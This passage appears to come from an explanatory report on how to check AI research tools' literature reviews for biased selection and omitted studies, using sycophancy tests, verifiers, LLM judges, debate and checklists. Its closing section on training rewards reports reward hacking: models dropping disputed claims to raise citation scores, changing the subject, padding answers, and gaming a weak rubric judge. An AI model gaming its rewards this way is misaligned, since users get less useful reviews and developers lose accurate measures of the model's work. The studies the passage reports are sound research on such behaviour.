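*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) suggests how to interpret the two answers. The researchers presented a model with opposing opinions separately, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, and classed it as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with both opinions more than 60% of the time. Similarly, a research tool that recommends the drug in one chat and rejects it in the other is probably agreeing with the user. If it reaches the same conclusion in both, the user's wording probably didn't determine it, but both reports could still omit the same paywalled studies.

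A second run that suggests the opposite answer would probably add more for some models than for others. In Xiao and Yu's experiments on fictional people and events, GPT-5.6 Luna included a wrong name suggested by the user in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. The share of its searches that returned mostly documents favouring the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%. Suggesting the opposite would probably have steered it towards the other documents, and suggesting the correct answer did raise its accuracy by 30.5 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, a wrong suggestion raised the share of searches favouring that answer only from 39% to 46%, so a second run would probably find less new evidence. The experiments did not test rerunning a full literature review.

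It is also unclear how much people gain from reading both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions with help from an old OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but made people's probability estimates less accurate overall.

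Studies of AI debates are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after they saw two AI systems argue opposite sides, a better result than with a single AI adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's confidence rose from 57% to 73% after they heard from a single adviser, while their accuracy fell. In a debate, though, each side can respond to the other's arguments, which isn't possible with two separate reports.

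### Asking for counterevidence

A reader can also stay in one chat and tell the tool to look for evidence against its conclusion. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. They added an instruction either to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source for each candidate answer. The table shows the change in correct answers, in percentage points.

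| Model | Search for counterevidence | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The wrong suggestion had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 42 points, and asking for counterevidence reversed nearly all of that loss. Sonnet 4.6 had no loss to reverse. MiniMax's rate of opening documents that contradicted the user rose by 7 points, but it did worse. GLM-5's rate barely changed, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points. Checking whether a tool opened the contrary studies is therefore a poor way to tell whether it took them into account.

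If the tool looks for counterevidence and finds none, that may be only weak evidence that none exists. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) measured how many of the papers known to contradict a scientific claim appeared in a search system's first 50 results. A standard system found 47.4% of them and the paper's own system found 67.8%. Both figures are probably too high, because most of the known papers came from the two systems' own results.

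Suppose a search finds each contrary paper 47.4% of the time, independently of the others. If there are five such papers, the chance of finding none is 0.526⁵, or 4%. If there is only one, the chance is 53%. Finding none is therefore fairly good evidence against a large body of contrary work, but poor evidence against a single contrary paper. The evidence is weaker still if all the contrary papers use terms that the search didn't try.

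### Building several hypotheses into the search

A developer can make a tool explore competing hypotheses from the start. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, first looked at where search agents go wrong. On a benchmark of hard web-search puzzles, about 78% of the failures happened early, before the agent had found a reliable direction. Their system, HypoSearch, tries to prevent this:

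1. An agent decides whether the question has several plausible lines of inquiry. If it doesn't, the system searches in the ordinary way.
2. If it does, the agent writes up to five hypotheses.
3. The system runs a separate, limited search for each hypothesis. Each search reports the evidence for and against its hypothesis and anything it could not resolve.
4. Another agent compares these findings. It either answers the question or writes better hypotheses for another round.

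Keeping the searches separate prevents an early result in one from redirecting the others. The researchers compared HypoSearch with a single search and with the most confident of five independent searches.

| Model | Puzzles: one search / best of five / HypoSearch | Research reports: one search / best of five / HypoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.3 / 63.3 / 66.7 | 53.0 / 53.6 / 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.7 / 58.3 / 60.0 | 40.9 / 43.5 / 45.8 |
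| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.3 / 60.0 / 63.3 | 51.2 / 51.6 / 52.1 |

HypoSearch improved on a single search by 8 to 13 points on the puzzles, but by only 1 to 5 points on research reports. Some of the gain came from searching more, since five independent searches also helped. With Kimi K2.5, HypoSearch made about three times as many tool calls on the puzzles as a single search. All the puzzle scores are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that there were only 60 puzzles. If so, HypoSearch with Qwen solved one more puzzle than the best of five independent searches.

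Each puzzle has one right answer, and the report scores measure how well a report meets a list of requirements, so neither measures whether HypoSearch gives a more balanced picture of a disputed literature. A reader can imitate the method by investigating each hypothesis in a separate chat and comparing the results.

### Counting which way the studies point

A reader can check for one-sided selection by tabulating the direction of every eligible study's findings and marking which studies the review cites. In the ten-trial example, 80% of the cited trials were favourable, compared with 40% of the eligible trials.

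This comparison is more informative than checking whether the review mentions both sides. An answer with twenty statements for a position and one against it is not one-sided under the definition used by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. The ten-trial review could pass under the same definition because it cites one null trial.

A gap between the two shares could also be due to chance. There are 252 ways to choose five trials out of ten, and only six include all four favourable ones, so a tool that chose at random would produce this result 2.4% of the time. If the review had instead cited three favourable trials and two null ones, its favourable share would be 60%, still well above 40%. But a random choice would include at least three favourable trials 26% of the time, so this gap would be weak evidence of bias.

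A low probability shows only that the choice was unlikely to be random, not that the review had no good reason for it.

Several papers can also report on the same patients. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting papers as independent evidence if they analyse the same dataset. If two of the four favourable papers described one trial, the table should show three favourable trials out of nine overall and three out of four among those cited.

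The reader still needs a list of eligible studies to make the comparison. An existing systematic review is the best source if there is one. Otherwise, the reader can combine the studies found by the opposite-hypothesis runs and by citation chasing, although the table will then omit any study that none of these searches found.

### Models that pick a side

Language models often choose a side when the evidence is mixed, which is a problem if a reader asks one to label each study's direction. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four models on 150 fact-checking claims whose evidence human annotators had labelled as conflicting. Each model received all the annotators' evidence and could label it as supporting the claim, refuting the claim, conflicting or insufficient.

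One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. In an earlier test, a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

The main prompt strongly encouraged the models to report conflicts, with a description of when to use the "conflicting" label, three examples and an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to one side. Xu also tried a neutral prompt that only briefly explained the four labels, and a version of the main test in which the model first listed the evidence on each side. The table shows how often each model picked a side on the conflicting claims.

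| Model | Main prompt | Neutral prompt | After listing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |

More searching would not fix these errors, because the models already had the evidence for both sides. In many cases they had apparently detected the conflict too. When Xu asked in a new chat whether the evidence pointed both ways, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45.

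Listing the evidence first corrected at most about half of these errors. With this step, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer claims with conflicting evidence, but wrongly reported a conflict on 11 more claims with one-sided evidence.

Some of what Xu counts as errors may be reasonable judgements. "Refutes" is a fair answer about masks if the claim concerns people in general. Two reviewers relabelled 20 of the claims and agreed on only ten. One labelled three claims as conflicting, and the other gave that label to two different claims.

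Asking the model for quotations on each side is a safer way to fill in a direction table than asking it for a verdict. It is also safer to keep a separate column for mixed results, such as a trial that found less pain but no improvement in movement.

### Comparing the wording with the sources

A reader can check a review's stated certainty by taking its main conclusion and looking in the cited papers for anything that should weaken it. Singha Roy and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for an AI agent that does this, and a person can use them too. The agent scores each contrary finding by how much it should limit the claim:

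| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Directly contradicts the main claim |
| 4 | Sets a firm limit on the claim that the review doesn't state |
| 3 | Adds a meaningful qualification |
| 2 | Puts weak or indirect pressure on the claim |
| 1 | Has little bearing on it |

What counts as contrary evidence depends on how the claim is worded. If a review says a method is "usually best", evidence that it sometimes loses is consistent with the claim, but evidence that it often loses is not. If the review says the method is unreliable, a paper in which it works well is contrary evidence. The instructions also say that a carefully limited claim will often have no contrary findings, and that the agent should not stretch to find some.

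Suppose a review says a drug "relieves symptoms", but all the trials it cites lasted six weeks. The trial length would probably score 4, and adding "over six weeks" to the sentence would fix the problem.

This check covers only the papers the review cites, but a reader who has made a direction table can compare the same sentence with all eligible studies.

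## Can an expert or a second AI find the gaps?

The checks so far leave the searching and comparing to the reader. Asking an expert or a second AI system what is wrong with the review would be less work. However, experts are better at judging a specific objection than at finding the fault themselves, and AI judges are much better at spotting an error in the text than at noticing an omission.

### Specialists checking reports from their own fields

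*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested experts under favourable conditions. The experts were doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author paper in the area. Each expert wrote six research questions for deep research tools to answer, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The experts compared about 40 sentences from each of these reports with the published literature. The main test set has 15 reports, which suggests there were only five experts.

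Among these sentences the researchers hid 143 test claims whose answers they already knew. The experts knew that there was a hidden test, and their full pay depended on passing it. The claims were of two kinds:

- For the 120 false claims, the researchers altered a real sentence from a report to introduce the kind of error that deep research tools make. Some cited the wrong paper, some reversed cause and effect, and some dropped a qualifier.
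- For the 23 true claims, they picked narrow sentences with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person confirmed that the source supported each one.

The experts got 60.8% of the test claims right. Marking them all as unsupported would have scored 84%, so most of the experts' mistakes must have been planted errors they missed.

### Ruling on a dispute

Huang and colleagues then had AI verifiers challenge the experts' answers, in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

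1. A verifier checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons.
2. Where the verdict differs from the current answer, the verifier submits its evidence as a challenge.
3. The expert compares the two sets of reasons, and changes the answer only if the verifier's are stronger.
4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised answers.

The experts went through three rounds of disputes, each with a stronger verifier, without knowing how good any of the verifiers was. Their accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% unaided to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%. (The paper counts the unaided attempt as the first of four rounds.) The three dispute rounds took only about a third of the experts' total time because they rechecked only the disputed claims.

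The paper's percentages for the first round of disputes work out to these numbers of test claims:

| | Claims | Expert right before | Expert right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the verifier was right | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| Only the expert was right | 23 | 23 | 19 |
| Both were right | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Both were wrong | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 143 | 87 | 115 |

On the 63 claims where the experts and the verifier disagreed, the experts' accuracy rose from 37% to 81% after they reconsidered. Adopting the verifier's answer every time would have given 63%, so the experts were weighing the evidence and not just deferring. Some of the gain could have come from taking a second look.

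The 16 claims that both the expert and the verifier got wrong are the closest thing here to an omission. Because the two agreed, nobody challenged or rechecked those claims. Only a better verifier in a later round could reopen them.

The same limit appeared when AI agents took over the expert's role. Their rulings were more accurate than the answers they reviewed, and it made little difference whether the stronger agent judged the weaker one or the other way round. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents were limited by the evidence they had gathered, not by their skill at judging it.

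### The verifier

Older fact-checkers usually split a sentence into small facts and compare each with snippets from a search engine. The new verifier, DeepFact-Eval, does more reading:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several search queries and summarises the documents they return.
3. It goes back to each document with detailed questions about points that the summary may have left out.
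4. It gives a verdict, or searches again if the evidence is thin and its budget allows.

DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1, scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark. The best older checker scored 58.5%, and a general research agent given the same job scored 69.1%. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, since two versions of it had helped revise the benchmark's answers. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of up to ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

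All the test claims were sentences in a report, so the study did not measure whether anyone noticed omissions. But a verifier that searches beyond the cited papers can catch some omissions indirectly. In the ten-trial example, a verifier checking the claim that the drug works might find the null trials and mark the claim inconclusive. It would miss omitted findings that don't contradict any sentence in the report.

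### Do people notice omissions?

Some evidence about human reviewers comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted errors.

A physician can tell from general training that a message should mention an allergy, but an expert reading a literature review can notice that a paper is missing only if they know it exists or know the field well enough to expect one like it. The international health policy panel described earlier suggested only studies that the reports already included.

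### Language models and missing text

The simplest way to test whether a language model can find omissions is to give it the original to compare with. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed 14 models poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, each with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. They graded the answers by F1 score, which is high only if a model names most of the missing lines and few others.

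When asked to find removed lines, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems, but only 31% on code. Finding inserted stray lines was easier, and the three models tested on this scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because the attention mechanism works by looking up relevant parts of the input, and a deleted line leaves nothing to look up. In support of this, putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. A checker can't do the same for a literature review, because placing the markers requires knowing where the gaps are.

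These models are now well out of date, and ordinary software can compare two copies of a text perfectly. The weakness matters more when there is no original to compare against, and two tests from 2026 suggest that it persists in that case, at least in the models they used.

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges read worked solutions to problems and said whether the answer followed. Some solutions were missing a required step, and others contained an invented fact. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. No judge flagged more than 22% of the solutions with a missing step. Accepting these solutions was sometimes reasonable, because a reader could infer the missing step from the rest.

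In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. The models detected a planted wrong entry six to seven times as often as a planted omission. Because the models also reported problems in sound keys, the researchers subtracted those false alarms. On a task where the complete answer was known, the remaining detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 points for omissions, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

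The same paper describes a way around the problem. Three small models had to pick out the words in a short list that fitted a rule, such as containing a double letter. They scored between 0.26 and 0.48 (out of 1) when they wrote out the matching words, but at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it to the list. Letting a model reason before answering also helped, raising GPT-5.1's score for writing out the words from 0.67 to 0.98.

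For a literature review, the equivalent is to ask a model whether each document in turn meets the inclusion criteria, rather than which papers are missing. This needs clear criteria and a fixed pool of documents, the same conditions that make completeness checkable.

### Removing facts from research reports

A closer test is to remove facts from a research report and see whether an LLM judge lowers its score. In *Super Research*, Dong, You and colleagues (2026) did this with 120 AI-written reports. They made one version of each with one to three facts removed and another with one to three relevant facts added. The judge rated each version's breadth and depth out of 10, and its scores moved in the right direction only 15% to 22% of the time.

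A different metric, which checked each report against a prepared network of facts and conclusions, moved in the right direction 57% to 80% of the time. That comparison favors the metric, because the added facts came from the same network. A long report may reasonably keep its score of 7 out of 10 after losing one fact, but then the overall score doesn't show whether that fact was the one large trial that contradicts the rest.

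*Time to REFLECT* tested judges on 200 pairs of reports. Each pair had an original and a version with one planted fault, such as a neglected aspect of the question or a conclusion with its evidence removed. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so a tie counted as a failure. The best judge succeeded on 47.5% of the pairs. In the category that includes incomplete coverage, the best result was 43.1%.

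Judging the reports passage by passage raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 32.5% to 56.9%. This makes faults within a passage easier to see, but it may not help with a subject the report omits, because there is no passage about it to judge.

Neither test removed every trace of a key study from a literature review. A judge would find that omission harder to detect than a missing supporting detail, because nothing in the remaining text would indicate that the study existed.

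### Turning an absence into a list of things to check

Fox and colleagues found a partial remedy using notes of medical consultations. They took notes that matched the consultation's transcript and made one change to each, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of an LLM judge, each given the transcript, then scored the changed notes and the originals separately.

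The judges scored the changed note below the original 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. (These figures count a tie as half, so 50% is chance.)

In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note. Asking it whether anything important was missing mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. Two versions of the judge flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that had an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Voting among eight answers and rewording the prompt did not fix this.

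Breaking the task into two steps helped. The system first lists the facts established in the transcript, then checks whether each one is in the note. That way, it answers a specific question about each fact instead of a vague question about what is missing.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge, reading the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
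| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best method still missed almost two-thirds of the faulty notes. The comparison also somewhat favors the long prompt, which needed reasoning to work, because the ordinary judge ran with reasoning turned off. Without any list, a judge from the Gemini family flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and raised few false alarms. All the methods performed poorly when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere.

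In a literature review, the documents that the tool opened can serve as the transcript. A checker with the search log can list the main findings of each document and look for them in the review. In the ten-trial example, this would reveal a null trial that the tool read but left out, but not the five trials it never opened, because their findings would not be on the list.

### What goes on a coverage checklist

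Many benchmarks score coverage with a checklist written in advance. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, spent more than 1,500 hours building 100 research tasks and their checklists:

1. Experts draft a question. Two deep research tools suggest what might need clarifying, and the experts make the scope explicit.
2. GPT-5 breaks the final question into yes-or-no items.
3. Annotators label each item as appropriate, inappropriate, valid but unnecessary, or in need of change.
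4. A second group reviews the labels, and a third settles disagreements and refines the checklist.

One question is about the size of the US market for enterprise AI services. Its nine items include whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025, and whether it covers only the US. Two LLM judges answer the items for each report, and the benchmark averages their scores.

Judging specific items is more reliable than giving an overall impression. When Wang and colleagues asked judges for a single rating from 0 to 10, the ratings agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time. A judge whose initial assessment of a report was favourable rarely went on to examine it closely.

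The items come from the question, however, so they cover only what somebody already expects the answer to contain. A checklist for the ten-trial example might cover the drug's effectiveness, its side effects and the quality of the trials. A review citing five trials could pass every item. Only someone who knew about a particular null trial could add an item for it.

Validation has a similar weakness. The four labels apply only to items already on the list, so annotators can't use them to mark an item as missing, although the last group can still add one.

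A longer checklist helps if its items are specific. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, scoring with a checklist of about 25 items ranked the complete note above the one with an omission 65% of the time, compared with 82% for a list of about 62 facts. Both lists came from the transcript. An open literature has no equivalent record, so a checklist for it is only as complete as its author's search.

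### Letting a rival make the case

The experts in Huang and colleagues' study did much better when somebody else raised the objection. A reader could check for omissions the same way, by asking a critic to name missing studies and then ruling on each one. This resembles AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who may be unable to answer the original question alone but can settle the smaller points that the argument reduces it to.

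Applied to a literature review, the argument runs:

1. If a review is incomplete, at least one eligible study is missing from it.
2. A critic who has found a missing study can name it.
3. A judge can quickly check whether a named study exists, meets the criteria and is absent from the review.
4. A critic who wins by naming a missing study will look for one, and will find it if it exists.
5. So if the critic names nothing, the review is probably complete.

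The first premise is true by definition, and the second is hard to dispute. The third holds when the review has written criteria, because without them the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether a study belongs. In the ten-trial example, a critic names one of the null trials, and the judge confirms in a few minutes that it belongs in the review. The review's author must then add it or justify leaving it out, and nobody has had to prove that the review is complete.

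Experiments give the third premise some support. Huang and colleagues' experts accepted most correct challenges and rejected most mistaken ones, and people in the debate experiment mentioned earlier became more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue. A person should probably make the final decision about whether a missing study changes the conclusion, because language models often favor one side when the evidence is mixed.

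In these experiments, people judged claims they were given. The experiments did not test whether a critic would find a study that nobody had listed, so they provide little evidence about the fourth premise, on which the conclusion depends.

### Critics who search the same places

The fourth premise fails if the critic can't reach the missing study. In the Spanish plume searches, for example, ChatGPT Deep Research found 40 of the 102 articles. All five tools together found 57, so the other four, acting as critics, could have named only 17 of the 62 articles that ChatGPT missed. Once the review's author had added those 17, the critics would have had no more omissions to report, though 45 articles would still have been missing.

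One critic with better access would have named more of the missing articles than four with the same access. With a university library login, Claude Code found 79 of the articles. Even if those included everything ChatGPT found, Claude Code could have named at least 39 of the 62 missing articles. It therefore makes sense to choose a critic that searches different places, such as subscription journals or a regional database, and not merely one from another company.

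### Critics who pad the list

A critic can also report too many omissions. If it earns credit for each one, it has a reason to list every eligible paper, however minor. For the Spanish plume, most of those papers would mention it only in passing. If each challenge took five minutes to check, a list of 100 would take more than eight hours.

Fox and colleagues had a similar problem with a simple method that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that omitted any of them. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no sensible note records everything said.

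One remedy is to grade the omissions by importance, which requires written rules. When two models graded the importance of the same details without written rules, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models using a written guide reached 0.66. For a literature review, the rules could require the critic to say which conclusion each omitted study would change, and by how much.

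A judge could also limit the critic to its three strongest challenges. This reduces the work but can hide the scale of the problem, since the critic would raise three challenges whether the review missed three studies or 50. Alternatively, the judge could accept the long list and check 20 entries drawn at random. If 15 of those 20 are valid and important, about three-quarters of the list probably is too.

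### What a critic's silence is worth

A critic that says nothing may have searched thoroughly and found no gap, or it may have been unable to find one.

The more often a critic finds the gaps that exist, the more reassuring it is when the critic reports none. Suppose half of all reviews have an important omission. The first three rows of this table use the detection and false-alarm rates from the medical notes, and the last row describes a hypothetical, much better critic.

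| Critic | Chance of an omission after an objection | Chance of an omission after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the whole text | 56% | 50% |
| Separate listing and checking | 90% | 44% |
| One long prompt | 86% | 40% |
| Finds 90% of gaps, with 5% false alarms | 95% | 10% |

The figures would differ for literature reviews, which are a different task, but the pattern should hold for any critic that misses most gaps and rarely raises a false alarm. Any gap such a critic reports is worth checking, but a report of no gaps barely changes the odds that the review has some.

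A reader can test a critic by adapting the hidden test claims from Huang and colleagues' study. The reader removes ten eligible studies and every mention of them from the review, gives it to the critic, and counts how many of the ten the critic names. If the critic names only two, its failure to find other gaps is weak evidence that there are none. Naming nine is a better sign, but the critic would probably find less than 90% of the real omissions, because a search had already found all the studies the reader removed.

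## What happens when these checks become training rewards?

Developers can use the same checks to judge a research tool's reports and to train the tool. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Training with rewards works best when a program can recognise a right answer, such as the only solution to a maths problem or code that passes a set of tests. Literature reviews are harder to score because two good reviews of the same question may have almost no sentences in common, and usually nobody has a full list of the studies they should include. Developers therefore reward things they can measure, such as citation support, the number of checklist items covered, or an LLM judge's preference for one report over another. A model may then learn to raise its score without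 writing better reviews, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Training DR Tulu

OpenAI has trained its deep research tool partly on open-ended tasks that it grades with rubrics, or weighted checklists, according to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). For a full account of such training, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, describe how they built a small open research agent. They first trained an existing model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 16,000 examples of research by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions:

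1. For about 5,000 of the questions, the software searches the web and GPT-4.1 writes a first checklist from the results. The other 4,000 come with a checklist.
2. The model researches each question several times and writes a report each time.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the reports and adds new criteria. Some reward useful material that a report found, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word so that the citations match.
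4. A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The software takes a weighted total and adds separate rewards for format, searching and citations.
5. An algorithm called GRPO makes the model more likely to write reports like those that beat the group's average.
6. The software drops any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and keeps the ones that separate the reports best.

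Qwen3-8B with search tools averaged 31.9 across four benchmarks. Its average rose to 53.9 after the imitation stage and to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deep research tool scored 64.9.

Successors from 2026 mostly change how the checklist is written. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) creates each question and its checklist together from a tree of evidence. The checklist determines 50% of the reward, format and citation quality 20% each, and searching 10%. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent researches each question before the checklist is written. Models trained this way on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples outperformed DR Tulu. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write checklists that reflect human preferences. Agents trained with these checklists outperformed agents trained with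 checklists written by GPT-5.

All four of DR Tulu's benchmarks also use checklists, so its gains don't show that it omits fewer studies or frames them more fairly. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test of overstatement, the judge marked 61% of DR Tulu's conclusions as overstated. They did not test Qwen3-8B before it was trained to become DR Tulu, so it is unclear whether the training increased or reduced overstatement.

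A high training reward can also be misleading. When Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model earned more reward during training but did much worse on the benchmarks. Within a single training run, though, benchmark scores usually rose with reward.

### Omissions that every attempt shares

This kind of training is poor at correcting omissions that all of a model's attempts share, because it compares the attempts only with each other. Suppose the model writes eight reports on the drug in the ten-trial example, and all eight miss the same null trial. GPT-4.1 writes new criteria by comparing those eight reports, so it is unlikely to add one about that trial. Even if the first checklist did mention the trial, all eight reports would score zero on that item, which would lower every score equally and not change which reports beat the group's average.

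If only one of the eight reports finds the trial, the item helps that report outscore the others, and the model learns from it. The method can therefore reinforce a lucky find, but it can't teach a model to find a study that none of its attempts reach, such as one behind a paywall.

### Writing only safe sentences

A model can get a high score for citation support by avoiding claims that are hard to support. DR Tulu's citation reward is

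reward = 0.6 × *F* + 0.4 × *V*

where *V* is the share of citations that point to a passage the model retrieved, and *F* is the average score of the report's claims. A cited claim scores 1 if its sources are relevant and fully support it, and 0.67 if they are relevant but only partly support it. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge decides that it doesn't need one, and 0 if it does.

Suppose a report makes ten claims and all its citations are valid. The citations fully support six claims and partially support the other four, which are about disputed points. *F* is 0.87 and the reward is 0.92. If the model replaces those four claims with remarks that need no citation, such as "more research would be valuable", the reward rises to 1 even though the report tells the reader less.

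The checklist should discourage this if it has items about the disputed points. Shao and colleagues also turned off the citation reward after the first 650 training steps. In a comparison that continued to step 1,300, average benchmark scores were 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it, so the reward made little difference at that stage.

Al Kalbani and colleagues saw a similar pressure in their Spanish plume syntheses. They attribute the syntheses' lack of insight partly to their prompt, which penalised only unsupported statements. Because they applied this penalty by prompting already trained models, their work shows why a model might write cautiously but doesn't show that training makes it do so.

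In training experiments, models have learned to avoid errors by giving less useful answers, though these experiments did not involve literature reviews. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to give very short or uninformative answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model could also avoid errors by changing the subject. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were "not readily available", and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

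Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that answered from memory, with several combinations of three rewards. The accuracy reward was roughly the share of an answer's claims that were true. The detail reward grew with the number of true claims. The relevance reward depended on whether an LLM judge preferred the answer to one from the untrained model. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers.

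| Reward | Claims that were true | True claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

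Rewarding the model for accuracy and detail produced the most accurate answers but also the least popular, because the model added true statements that were less relevant to the question. Rewarding relevance as well largely fixed this but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. When the researchers gave detail more weight, the model padded its answers again.

The LLM judge's preference helped here because irrelevant text is visible on the page. It would probably help less with omissions, since LLM judges often fail to lower a report's score when someone removes a fact from it.

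### Covering the checklist and nothing else

The clearest evidence about checklists comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, to answer medical and science questions. During training, a judge model scored each answer against a checklist for that question. Some runs used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models also scored the answers, but its scores did not affect the training.

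With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On the medical questions, the share of criteria newly credited at each checkpoint that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required point. A literature review could gain credit through the second mistake by naming a study without reporting what it found.

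A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists were lopsided. About 90% of the weight was for containing something, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. In the ten-trial example, a checklist could require a review to cite all six null trials, but its author would struggle to anticipate every way a review could play them down.

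The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the researchers ran each set-up once. All the judges were language models, though the panel's marks agreed with human experts' marks about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

DR Tulu's negative criteria are one remedy, because GPT-4.1 can add a penalty when it detects a new bad behavior. But they can't prevent a behavior that hasn't appeared yet. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to do this by simulating how a model might exploit a checklist and repairing the checklist before training begins.

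### A padded list against a selective one

If the reward is recall, a model can raise it by citing everything it finds. Suppose the reference standard for a question contains 40 papers, and a model can produce any of three lists:

| List | Papers cited | Of these, in the standard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 25 | 20 | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Padded | 200 | 30 | 75% | 15% | 25% |
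| Very short | 5 | 5 | 12.5% | 100% | 22% |

The padded list wins if the reward is recall, even though 170 of its papers don't belong. The very short list wins if the reward is precision. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

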